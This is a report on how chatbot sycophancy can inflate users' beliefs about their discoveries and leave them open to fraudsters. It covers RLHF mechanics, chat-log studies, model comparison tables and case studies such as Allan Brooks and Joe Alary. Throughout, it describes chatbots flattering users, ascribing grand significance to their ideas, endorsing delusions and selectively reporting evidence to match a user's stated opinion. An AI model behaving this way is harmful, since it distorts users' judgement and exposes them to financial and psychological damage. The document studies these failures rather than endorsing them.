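# How AI-Inflated Grandiosity Can Leave Users Open to Human Predators

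## The problem and its basic concepts

A woman reads in a chatbot's reply that her design for a new battery is worth billions, and she announces the discovery on social media. A stranger writes to her, offering to invest $2 million once she pays $4,000 for the legal paperwork.

The woman is invented, but real cases of this kind exist. Psychiatrists and computer scientists study how conversations with a chatbot can convince someone that they have made a great discovery, built a priceless invention or received a mission, while criminologists study how fraudsters choose people and take their money. A belief that a chatbot encouraged may leave the user open to a second harm, from another person. In this report, an inflated belief is a user's false or greatly exaggerated belief about their own discovery, talent, wealth or mission, which a chatbot has encouraged. Such a belief may or may not amount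 to a delusion.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure behind ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a set of ideal answers. It then produces its own answers, reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

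Users can like an answer because it is accurate or because it flatters them, and a score that records only whether they liked it does not distinguish the two. Relying on such scores can lead to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. The term describes a pattern in the output and does not imply a motive.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the mechanism mathematically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two answers' scores corresponds to how often people preferred one to the other. Training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case, the new probability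 of an answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

A hypothetical example shows how this training can turn a slight preference among raters into a majority of a chatbot's replies. Suppose that before training, the chatbot endorses a certain false claim in 30 of 100 replies and corrects it in the other 70, and that raters prefer the endorsement 55 times out of 100. Endorsements rise to about 34 in 100 if training pushes gently toward what raters prefer (β = 1), and to about 54 if it pushes harder (β = 5).

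By the same formula, training reduces endorsement if the raters prefer correction, and there is little endorsement to amplify if the model almost always corrects the claim to begin with. The second condition probably protects someone who misremembers the boiling point of water better than it protects an inventor with an untested battery, because the model could not have learned a settled answer about the battery. This comparison is an inference from the formula.

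In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the company's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Raters' preference for agreement may be only one reason chatbots agree too much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines two other possible sources. One is the automated grader, a language model that scores answers in place of a person and can turn a value such as supportiveness into a rule that rewards validation. The other is personalisation, in which the chatbot receives a profile of the user along with the question. Because agreement is not a fault when the user is right,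 the paper counts only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

Shapira and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean endorsing a false belief that the user's own message conveys. The woman with the battery may have conveyed no such belief; perhaps she only asked whether her design was any good. The failing in her case is excessive praise for the design, which a broader use of the term also covers.

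### Confidence, grandiosity, overvalued ideas and delusions

Suppose the woman thinks her battery will probably work, sends a prototype to a laboratory, and gives up when the prototype fails. This is confidence, which may be misplaced but responds to evidence.

Grandiosity is an exaggerated sense of one's own importance, gifts or prospects. She is now sure that she understands batteries better than engineers who have spent their careers on them, and that only she could have found the answer. Grandiosity comes in degrees, occurs in people with no mental illness, and need not involve arrogance. Isham, Griffith and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions*, argue that even grandiose delusions, the clinical extreme, matter to people mainly for the purpose, belonging or identity they provide. They suggest renaming them "delusions of exceptionality".

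An overvalued idea is a single belief that has come to dominate a person's life. The German psychiatrist Karl Wernicke coined the term in 1892 for patients whose dominant, emotionally charged beliefs were exaggerated but still made sense given their personality and history. If the woman has always wanted to prove herself to a family of engineers, and has now left her job for the battery, an observer can understand why. Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overvalued Ideas* that an overvalued idea differs from a delusion because it can be understood in this way, and they reject the common view that it is a mild delusion.

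Clinical references differ on how firmly people hold overvalued ideas. eMedicine's *Delusional Disorder* describes an overvalued idea as an unreasonable belief that is not firmly held and may give way to persuasion, while Dork and colleagues describe such ideas as rigid and resistant to counter-evidence. A sceptical friend has a fair chance of talking the woman round if eMedicine is right, but may achieve nothing or even harden her view if Dork and colleagues are. The concept also fits inflated beliefs imperfectly, because overvalued ideas often grow out of convictions that a whole culture or group shares, such as ideals of thinness, whereas a belief in one's own world-changing battery belongs to one person.

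The DSM-5-TR, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Neither definition depends on how strange the belief sounds. Grandiose delusions concern special powers, wealth, mission or identity. In the DSM-5 description that PsychDB reproduces, which could easily apply to an inventor, the person is convinced of having a great but unrecognised talent or insight, or of having made an important discovery. When grandiose belief extends to objects, psychiatrists call it a "delusion of invention", according to *Understanding delusions*. The woman's belief would have been a delusion if she had taken every failed test as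 further proof that the battery worked.

The distinction between an overvalued idea and a delusion probably matters less for the risk of fraud than it does in a clinic. According to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, people with overvalued ideas can come to believe that their cause is worth sacrificing status, relationships or assets for. Someone in that state may pay a stranger's fee without meeting the criteria for a delusion.

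### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers have used "AI psychosis" for cases in which people lost touch with reality during heavy chatbot use. The term is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis can include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and other symptoms besides delusions, while the reported chatbot cases consist mostly of delusions. Sim reports in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London has argued for this reason that "AI-associated delusions" is the better term.

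The other objection to "AI psychosis" is that it suggests the chatbot caused the illness. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, state that no reported case has established this. They distinguish two roles a chatbot might play. It might be an amplifier, which worsens existing symptoms, or a catalyst, which precedes new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The word "associated" is compatible with either role.

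Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer "AI-induced psychosis" because it ties the symptoms to the technology that preceded them. But they add that "induced" makes no causal claim, which removes most of the word's usual meaning. Au Yeung and colleagues make a better case for having a distinct name. A recognised label could prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, let health authorities count cases and put pressure on developers. They also warn that a label risks building a disorder out of anecdotes that existing diagnoses may already cover, and that "psychosis" carries stigma and is used loosely for mania or emotional dependence. They don't settle whether a new diagnosis is needed, and they use the term "AI-associated psychosis". Morrin co-wrote both King's College papers and is the source of the argument Sim reports, so the preference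 for "associated" does not come from three independent groups.

An AI-associated delusion is a fixed false belief that arose or grew in conversation with a chatbot, whatever its cause. Augustin and colleagues reserve the term for beliefs that the user and chatbot actively built together over sustained interaction. A grandiose AI-associated delusion is also an inflated belief if the chatbot encouraged it, but many inflated beliefs would not count as delusions.

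### Fraud, exploiters and honest contractors

Fraud is deliberate deception for gain. *Fraud Typologies* (2026), from Ghana's Financial Intelligence Centre, emphasizes that the deceiver intends to secure an unfair or unlawful advantage, so a mistake does not count as fraud. Beyond this basic definition, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Framework for a Taxonomy of Fraud* (2016), researchers and practitioners have classified frauds inconsistently, which distorts estimates of how common they are.

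In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays now to release a larger benefit that never comes. In investment fraud, the victim puts money into a venture or asset because of lies about what it is or what it will return. The stranger who writes to the woman calls himself an investor, but this is advance-fee fraud because she pays $4,000 to unlock his two million and acquires no stake in anything. It would have been investment fraud if he had persuaded her to move her savings into a sham fund that would supposedly finance her laboratory.

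Recovery fraud targets people who have already lost money by offering to help them get it back for a fee. This fraud can be hard to see in official figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), lists investment and advance-fee fraud as separate crime types, but its table of losses by type has no row for recovery fraud. A recovery fraud is presumably counted under another heading, where nothing shows that the victim had lost money before.

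An exploiter is a person who knowingly uses someone's inflated belief to obtain money, labour, property or control. The term covers more than fraud, since a self-appointed spiritual guide may take months of a follower's unpaid work without breaking any law. But it does not cover everyone who profits from the belief. A patent attorney may file an application for the battery and a web designer may build a site for it, and both may bill the woman for a project that could not have succeeded. They are honest contractors if they deliver what they sold and did not lie to sell it.

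A contractor becomes an exploiter when he feeds the client's belief in her project to win or prolong the work, or when he sells her something that has value only if that belief is true, knowing the belief is false. The designer would do both if he told her that investors were interested and that she needed a $30,000 "launch package." He can privately think the battery is nonsense and still sell her an ordinary website at an ordinary price without exploiting her.

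Exploitation is harder to identify when someone stays silent. An attorney who bills a client for a worthless application, and says nothing as she spends her savings on it, may be breaching a professional duty. Whether he is also exploiting her depends on what he understood about her belief, which outsiders can seldom establish.

A business partner who sincerely shares the belief is not an exploiter, even if both partners go bankrupt. Similarly, if the woman collects money from her relatives for a battery she truly believes in, they may lose it all without anyone having committed fraud.

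### Four links and a test

The sequence from chatbot to loss has four steps. The first is belief, when the woman comes to think her battery is worth billions. The second is exposure, when a potential exploiter learns of the belief or meets her because of it. Her public announcement is one route, and her own search for investors would be another. The third is transfer, when she gives up money, labour, property or control. The fourth is repetition, when the same stranger invents a customs charge or a new one offers to recover the first $4,000.

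The sequence can stop at any step. She may tell nobody, because she fears someone will steal the design. She may ignore the stranger's message, or her bank may stop the transfer. After one loss, she may trust no one again. An inflated belief could therefore lower the risk of fraud for some people by making them secretive, while raising it for others.

Compound harm occurs when the effects of a chatbot-encouraged belief make a second harm, by a human exploiter, more likely or more severe. Showing it requires comparing people who hold such beliefs with otherwise similar people who do not. In an invented example, 10 in every 1,000 people without an inflated belief lose money to an exploiter in a given year, and their average loss is $2,000. If 25 in every 1,000 comparable believers lose money, the belief has raised the chance of loss. If the number is still 10 but the average loss is $9,000,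 the belief has raised the size of the loss. If both figures are the same in the two groups, there is no compound harm, even if individual cases are distressing.

Finding users who are otherwise similar is difficult. A manic episode, for example, can bring grandiose ideas, long nights at the keyboard and reckless spending all at once, so a manic user might lose money to a stranger whether or not the chatbot had praised any invention. The belief and the loss would occur together, but the belief would not have caused the loss. Measuring the chatbot's contribution would require a second comparison, between believers whose chatbot encouraged them and believers without such encouragement. This comparison matters most where the chatbot at most amplified something already there.

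Nobody can observe what would have happened in a single case without the belief, so the evidence has to be indirect. Compound harm is more likely if the belief came before the exploiter's approach, the offer played on the belief, and the payment would have made no sense to someone who did not hold it. The woman's $4,000 payment meets all three conditions. If she had instead lost $4,000 to a fake text message about an undelivered parcel, the fraud would have been unrelated to her inflated belief and would not count as compound harm. Spending her savings on patent fees at the chatbot's suggestion would not count either, because no human exploiter would have taken part.

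## How chatbots inflate users' sense of their own importance

A chatbot can inflate an idea over a few ordinary messages. Suppose the woman with the battery writes that she has coated an electrode with cheap clay, and that her test cell seems to hold its charge longer. The chatbot calls this "a new architecture for energy storage". She likes the phrase and asks how to protect her architecture. The chatbot answers as if the architecture were established and lists the industries it could transform, although nobody has tested anything since her first message.

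Training that rewards the replies users like can favour a grand description over a plain one. The woman adopts the description because it puts her own idea in better words and seems to come from someone else who has thought about it. The chatbot then generates its next reply from the whole conversation, which now includes its own exaggeration and her acceptance of it. Its agreement gives her no evidence for the description, though she seems to have gained an ally.

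*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) found that chatbots in real conversations often rephrased a user's remark, extended it, and then told the user that the thought was unique and had grand implications. In one exchange, a user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might be evidence against its sentience. The chatbot called this a huge potential angle for AI research and philosophy.

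### What the chat logs contain

The study covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who considered their chatbot use psychologically harmful, or whose families did. Many of these people came from a support group for such users. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a language model score every message against them.

By this count, chatbots ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. The category covers only explicit claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, so it excludes ordinary encouragement. One chatbot told a user that the shift they had just described was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property). In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or eventually would. In one of these, it predicted interviews, validation and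 heavy recruitment.

Both percentages may be much too high. To check the labels, three researchers read each of 560 sampled messages, 20 per code. Across all codes, the language model's labels matched the researchers' majority verdict moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Its labels for grand significance were much less reliable, and the researchers confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages it had flagged. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be about 12% rather than 37.5%. For others' admiration, they confirmed neither of the two flagged messages. These checks are too small to support an exact correction, and the researchers often disagreed about what counted as grand. Even at 12%, though, about one reply in eight would contain such a claim.

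The figures come from severe cases. Participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often chatbots tell ordinary users that their ideas will change the world.

Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories. One user came to believe they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages that ascribed grand significance. Praise may keep people talking, but a user absorbed in a project would probably write more and attract more praise.

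### Whether the user or the chatbot drives the escalation

Perhaps these users would have become just as grandiose without a chatbot. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, but they used almost the same logs, so their findings are not independent evidence. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then modelled how each delusional message changed the odds that later messages would be delusional too.

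In the model, each delusional message influences later messages, and this influence accumulates but decays at a constant rate. The model tracks four influences separately, because the user and the chatbot can each affect the other's later messages and their own. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs significantly worse. This is evidence that the chatbot contributed to the users' delusions rather than only echoing them.

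| Path of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on the log-odds of delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had by far the strongest immediate effect, but more than three-quarters of it disappeared after one turn. The largest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. These earlier messages roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply, with an average effect of 1.09 on the log-odds scale.

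If the battery conversation worked this way, the woman's excitement would prompt the first exaggerated reply, and later replies would still exaggerate even after she moved on to duller questions. Sycophancy would be only part of the problem, because a chatbot could repeat an early mistake by staying consistent with it, without any further flattery.

The analysis shows the order of events but doesn't establish cause, so a manic episode could still explain a user's escalation. The labels also cover all delusions, including the belief that the chatbot is conscious, so the numbers may differ for grandiose beliefs alone.

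### What experiments show about agreement

Mehta and colleagues could not test their account by experiment, because deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical. Researchers can safely test for a milder effect, such as whether a sycophantic chatbot makes ordinary people surer of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

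In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. The effects were larger there: participants who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends.

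Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and rated their answers as better. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no significant difference, and neither did whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. This may matter for an inventor, who could easily mistake a chatbot's praise for a technical assessment.

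These experiments provide the causal evidence that the chat logs lack, but they concern quarrels. Feeling more justified in an argument with a friend is very different from believing that one has transformed energy storage. The same mechanism could plausibly affect both beliefs, but the experiments don't confirm this.

### How a careful reasoner can reach a false belief

The participants may have given the replies too much credit, but *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which even someone who weighs the evidence properly can develop false beliefs.

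The model's user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that the woman's battery works. In each round she states an opinion that reflects her current confidence. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. She knows exactly how likely each piece of evidence would be if the battery worked and if it did not. Her one mistake is to assume that the chatbot chooses which piece to report at random.

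Suppose the battery does not work. In Chandra and colleagues' settings, each test result still has a 40% chance of looking favourable, compared with 60% for a working battery. Each favourable report therefore multiplies her odds that the battery works by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). If she starts at 50%, one such report takes her to 60% and a second to 69%. After 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, she is over 99% sure that it works.

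With an impartial chatbot this would rarely happen, because only 40% of the reports would be favourable and her confidence would usually fall. A sycophantic chatbot reports whichever result supports the opinion she has just stated. Even if it never invents anything, it can report a favourable result whenever at least one of the two is favourable, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So as long as she keeps saying she believes in the battery, her confidence tends to rise, even though the battery is useless and every result she hears about is real.

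The same process can also lead her to the truth. If she voices doubt, the chatbot looks for an unfavourable result and finds one in 84% of rounds. Her early leanings, whether towards belief or doubt, therefore tend to grow stronger, even if the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. They first tested a chatbot that could invent evidence as well as select it. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim. False certainty was more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it.

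Warning users also helped only in part, since they still became falsely certain more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. A warned user in the model knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. If it agrees with her almost every time, she notices and stops learning from it. A chatbot that is sycophantic in half of its replies or fewer is harder to deal with, because some of its evidence is informative and she cannot tell which.

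Combining the two protections did not solve the problem either. Among warned users, a chatbot that selectively presented true evidence caused more false certainty than one that made up evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. Real users have also failed to act on their suspicions. Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but carried on.

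Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist the chatbot's influence. That seems too strong, because the ideal user gets all her evidence through the chatbot. A real inventor can send her battery to a laboratory, ask an engineer or lose interest, and any of these may protect her better than perfect reasoning about a biased source. The model also uses a single fixed claim, but when a chatbot inflates a user's sense of importance, the claim grows, for example from a battery that holds its charge to one worth billions.

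### How behaviour differs between models

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, but GPT-4o already had the problem before the update. Some of the evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which used excerpts from 18 users' real conversations, drawn from the same collection of chat logs, to test a range of models. Each model received the original conversation up to a given user message and wrote its own reply, which GPT-5.1 scored for 16 behaviours. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update, and ascribed grand significance in 45.1% of its replies.

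| Model | Ascribes grand significance (%) | Claims others admire the user (%) | Endorses a delusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.6 | 4.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 8.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5 | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6 | 8.6 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.3 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 11.8 | 59.8 |
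| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3 | 8.9 | 32.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.1 | 12.1 | 62.3 |
| Original replies in the logs | 81.8 | 30.3 | 85.4 |

OpenAI's models got worse after GPT-4 Turbo and then much better by GPT-5.4. Larger models within a family were not reliably safer. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, ascribed grand significance less often than the other two. The researchers advise against ranking companies by these numbers, because the models came out at different times.

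The percentages don't measure rates in everyday use, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had already displayed the behaviour in question and had every model continue from there. The scoring also relies on the definition of grand significance that human raters had found hard to apply.

Other features of the test may make the models look better than they are. The replay left out memory of earlier conversations, and it may not have reproduced the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but it scored far lower in the replay than those replies did. Selecting the worst excerpts would produce such a gap by itself, but the lack of memory and any missing instructions may have contributed. All the models were available by May 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

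Chatbots may be particularly sycophantic when users ask for praise. Keough (2026) gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy in *The Granularity Gap*. Demands for praise of the user's intellect or abilities produced the most, averaging 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5, while requests for help with unethical acts averaged 1.72. A short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the score for praise to 1.28, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour fairly easily.

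Keough's evidence is weaker than that of the larger research teams. A Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores were Keough, three family members and one other person he knew. The prompts were also explicit demands for praise, whereas an inventor may only ask whether a design is any good.

### Which replies could make fraud easier

Some inflated replies are more relevant to fraud than others. Moore and colleagues' published summaries of the 19 cases mention no exploiter, so the links below are inferences about how a reply might help one. The researchers did not count valuations, claims of urgency or advice to contact investors separately, and how often chatbots produce them is unknown.

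Once a user has a valuation, they can judge a stranger's offer against it. A $4,000 fee is a lot to pay for a clay-coated electrode that has never earned anything, but it looks trivial next to a patent worth billions. A prediction of fame could have a similar effect. If a chatbot has told the woman that companies will soon try to recruit her, she may see an unexpected message from an investor as the prediction coming true, when it should make her suspicious.

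A chatbot's claims of secrecy and danger may lead users to avoid people who could spot a fraud. In one log about AI sentience, the chatbot persuaded a user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had "worked very hard to suppress". An inventor who heard the same story about a battery might avoid university laboratories and established companies, and might hide the project from her family. If she also believes that a rival is about to file the same patent, she has a reason to pay before anyone can check the offer.

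When a chatbot explains away a failure, it can keep a user working on a project that still needs money. In one example from the study's codebook, a chatbot assures a user that an unsuccessful first run did not mean the idea was wrong, only that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". A user who accepts this may look for someone to fund the next phase.

Advice to contact other people could help or harm users, depending on whom they contact. One user who believed they had invented a way to see into the future decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. A space agency is unlikely to ask the user for money. An engineer who answers the woman's email may give her the first honest assessment of her battery. But if the chatbot suggests that she announce the discovery on social media or write to investors she finds there, she will be describing her hopes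 to unvetted strangers.

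## Documented cases of exploitation and how strong they are

Direct evidence of compound harm would be a case in which a chatbot encouraged an inflated belief and someone then knowingly exploited it. The case of Joe Alary, a Toronto television producer, comes close. He spent nearly $12,000 on code he thought would change the world, and became involved with an investor who threatened to kill him. But nobody has established that the investor was exploiting him.

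Other cases contain only part of this sequence. A case is adjacent evidence if a person came to harm, or took a false belief to outsiders, during heavy chatbot use, but nobody is known to have exploited them. A case is analogous evidence if someone deceived or exploited a person whose false belief had no known link to a chatbot.

| Case | Chatbot's role | Other person's role | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
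| Joe Alary, television producer | Delusions grew during ChatGPT use | Investor threatened him; motive unknown | Adjacent; direct if the investor knowingly used his belief |
| Adam Thomas, funeral director | Inflated his view of himself | No exploiter mentioned | Adjacent |
| Allan Brooks, recruiter | Told him he had made a mathematical discovery | No exploiter mentioned | Adjacent |
| "James", New York State | Drew him into a secret rescue mission | No exploiter mentioned | Adjacent |
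| Danish psychiatrist's patient, a student | Reinforced his grandiose delusions | No exploiter mentioned | Adjacent |
| Dennis Biesma, IT worker | He reports "AI psychosis" while using ChatGPT | Not established | Adjacent |
| 185 survey accounts | Validated beliefs in some accounts | Not recorded | Adjacent |
| "Monica", psychiatric patient | None mentioned | Medium asked her for money | Analogous |
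| "Collin", psychiatric patient | None mentioned | Online schemes took his unpaid work | Analogous |
| Retired cook in Hungary | None mentioned | Impostor pretended to love her | Analogous |

### Joe Alary and the investor

Landymore's *Man Wakes Up Homeless, Realizes He Fell Into AI Psychosis*, published on the news site Futurism, retells Alary's story from an interview in Slate magazine. Alary began by "messing with math" equations on ChatGPT. Soon he had delusions about mathematics and was writing code in days-long binges. He named the chatbot Aimee. When his workplace emailed to check on him, he replied that his project "could change the world" and suggested that the show do a feature on him. He told Slate that this had seemed logical at the time and that he had expected his colleagues to see his genius.

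By then he had spent nearly $12,000 on the code. He became manic, his therapist called the police to check on him, and he spent nearly two weeks in an institution. He also became involved with the investor, who threatened to kill him if he didn't "come up with the goods".

Landymore does not identify the investor, describe an agreement or say whether any money passed between the investor and the man. He reports no allegation of fraud. The $12,000 went towards creating the code, perhaps on computing time, software or hired programmers, and nothing connects it to the investor. The loss and the threat may have had little to do with each other, though together they look like a swindle.

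Alary said that grief comes fast "once you realize you were scammed". He more likely meant by the chatbot than by the investor, because he had just been describing how strange the whole episode sounded and how hard it was to talk about.

The threat weakly suggests that the investor believed in the code, had perhaps put money into it, and felt cheated, since someone who knew it was worthless would have had little reason to demand it. However, this inference rests on one phrase in a journalist's summary of another publication's interview, and "the goods" could have meant money.

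If the investor did believe in the code, the death threat was still a serious crime, but the investor was not an exploiter. Alary would have passed his false belief on to someone who then threatened him. A warning about fake investors would not have helped, because the danger would have come from making promises to a real one. The woman with the battery could face the same danger if she checked an investor's credentials, accepted the money in good faith and then had nothing to deliver.

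The investor presumably appeared after Alary had come to believe in his code, which would fit compound harm. A stronger case would also need an offer that exploited that belief and a transfer that made no sense without it, but Landymore describes neither. Dated messages, a contract or bank records might show whether the investor was a predator, a disappointed partner or something in between.

### Other chatbot users who came to harm

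Landymore also describes Adam Thomas, who asked chatbots for advice and almost immediately felt them inflating his view of himself. Over four months he lost his job as a funeral director, emptied his savings and moved into a van in the desert. He eventually woke up outdoors on a stranger's futon, with no money.

Thomas ended up poor, homeless and reliant on strangers, any of whom could have taken advantage of him, though nobody in this account tricked him out of his savings. An inflated belief might therefore expose someone to theft or fraud through the damage it causes, even if the offender never hears about the belief.

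In other cases, users spent the money on equipment. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, identified by his middle name, who spent $900 on a computer setup because he thought ChatGPT was a sentient being that he had to free from OpenAI. He kept the plan secret so that the company could not shut the chatbot down. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. This secrecy kept them from correcting him, but it may also have kept him away from anyone who would have charged him more to help free the chatbot.

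Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, told ChatGPT that he had not finished high school and asked how he could be making discoveries. The chatbot answered that his lack of schooling gave him a unique perspective. It then told him that his mathematics could break encryption, and he contacted government authorities in Canada and the United States to warn them.

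Nobody Brooks contacted responded, and he began to doubt his claims. He then took them to Google's Gemini chatbot, which eventually told him they were impossible. Brooks had reached the exposure step, since he had announced his belief widely, but the people he approached had no interest in exploiting it. Their silence helped him, because a stranger who wrote back with enthusiasm and a consulting fee might have given him the confirmation that the officials did not.

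Brooks later sued OpenAI. His complaint, as reported in CP24's *Ontario man alleges ChatGPT caused delusions, sues parent company OpenAI* (2025), cites an investigator's analysis of one long conversation. It alleges that OpenAI's own tools flagged 83% of the chatbot's more than 200 messages for "over-validation", and that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These allegations concern how his belief grew and don't show whether anyone tried to profit from it.

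*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a similar clinical case from 2025. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for personal advice. Within eight weeks he had developed severe mania, with delusions of grandeur and of reference (the belief that unrelated events concern oneself). He thought he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs.

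He contacted several politicians, and as his behaviour grew more erratic, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. His symptoms faded after he left, and seven months later he had none and was working full time.

A supposed method for predicting the stock market would interest a fraudster more than a theory about pi would. Someone could have offered the patient a trading account, a partnership or early access to a fund. No such offer appears in the case summary, and politicians were a comparatively safe audience. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. One case cannot establish this, because mania can begin in a man of his age without a chatbot, and his heavy chatbot use may have been partly a symptom.

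In AFP's *'I applied to be pope'*, Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker, says he suffered from "AI psychosis" while using ChatGPT and that it eventually led him to attempt suicide. His case would be direct evidence only if someone who took his money had exploited him. Harm this severe does not imply that anyone did, and neither would a ruinous bill from honest contractors.

### What 185 accounts of harm can show

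The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbot use and their families, has collected many more accounts. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, founded it in March 2025 while his uncle was in hospital, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The group had around 200 members, including friends and relatives as well as users, when NPR updated its report in August 2026.

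Brisson began by searching Reddit for people who described such experiences. He told NPR that he messaged about 25 of them in the first week and received around 10 responses, which described six deaths or hospitalisations. Because he sought out troubling stories, these figures don't show how often chatbot use ends in death or hospitalisation.

The group later gave researchers the responses to its online survey. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 185 of the 237 responses, excluding duplicates, empty answers and accounts with too little detail. Of the 185, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, friends or others. Two clinicians coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

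The raters judged delusions clearly present in 102 accounts. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 involved persecutory ones, and an account could contain both. Religious themes appeared in 18 of the 102, mystical or "technospiritual" themes in 17, and a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery in 16. If these proportions hold more widely, a false spiritual guide could find at least as many potential targets as a false investor could.

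Some of the 58 people may not have held an inflated belief, because a belief counts as inflated only if a chatbot encouraged it. The raters recorded that a chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions. The true number may be higher, because many accounts were short and some writers had probably never seen the conversations.

Financial loss appeared in 17 of the 185 accounts, or 9.2%. Eleven of the 17 came from people writing about someone else. The researchers listed "Financial Loss" on their form among the types of harm people could tick, but didn't ask who received the money. Their coding categories covered harm to others but not exploitation by others. A payment to a fake investor, a bill from an honest programmer and a computer bought to free a chatbot would all have counted as financial loss, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 17 cases,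 if any, involved exploitation.

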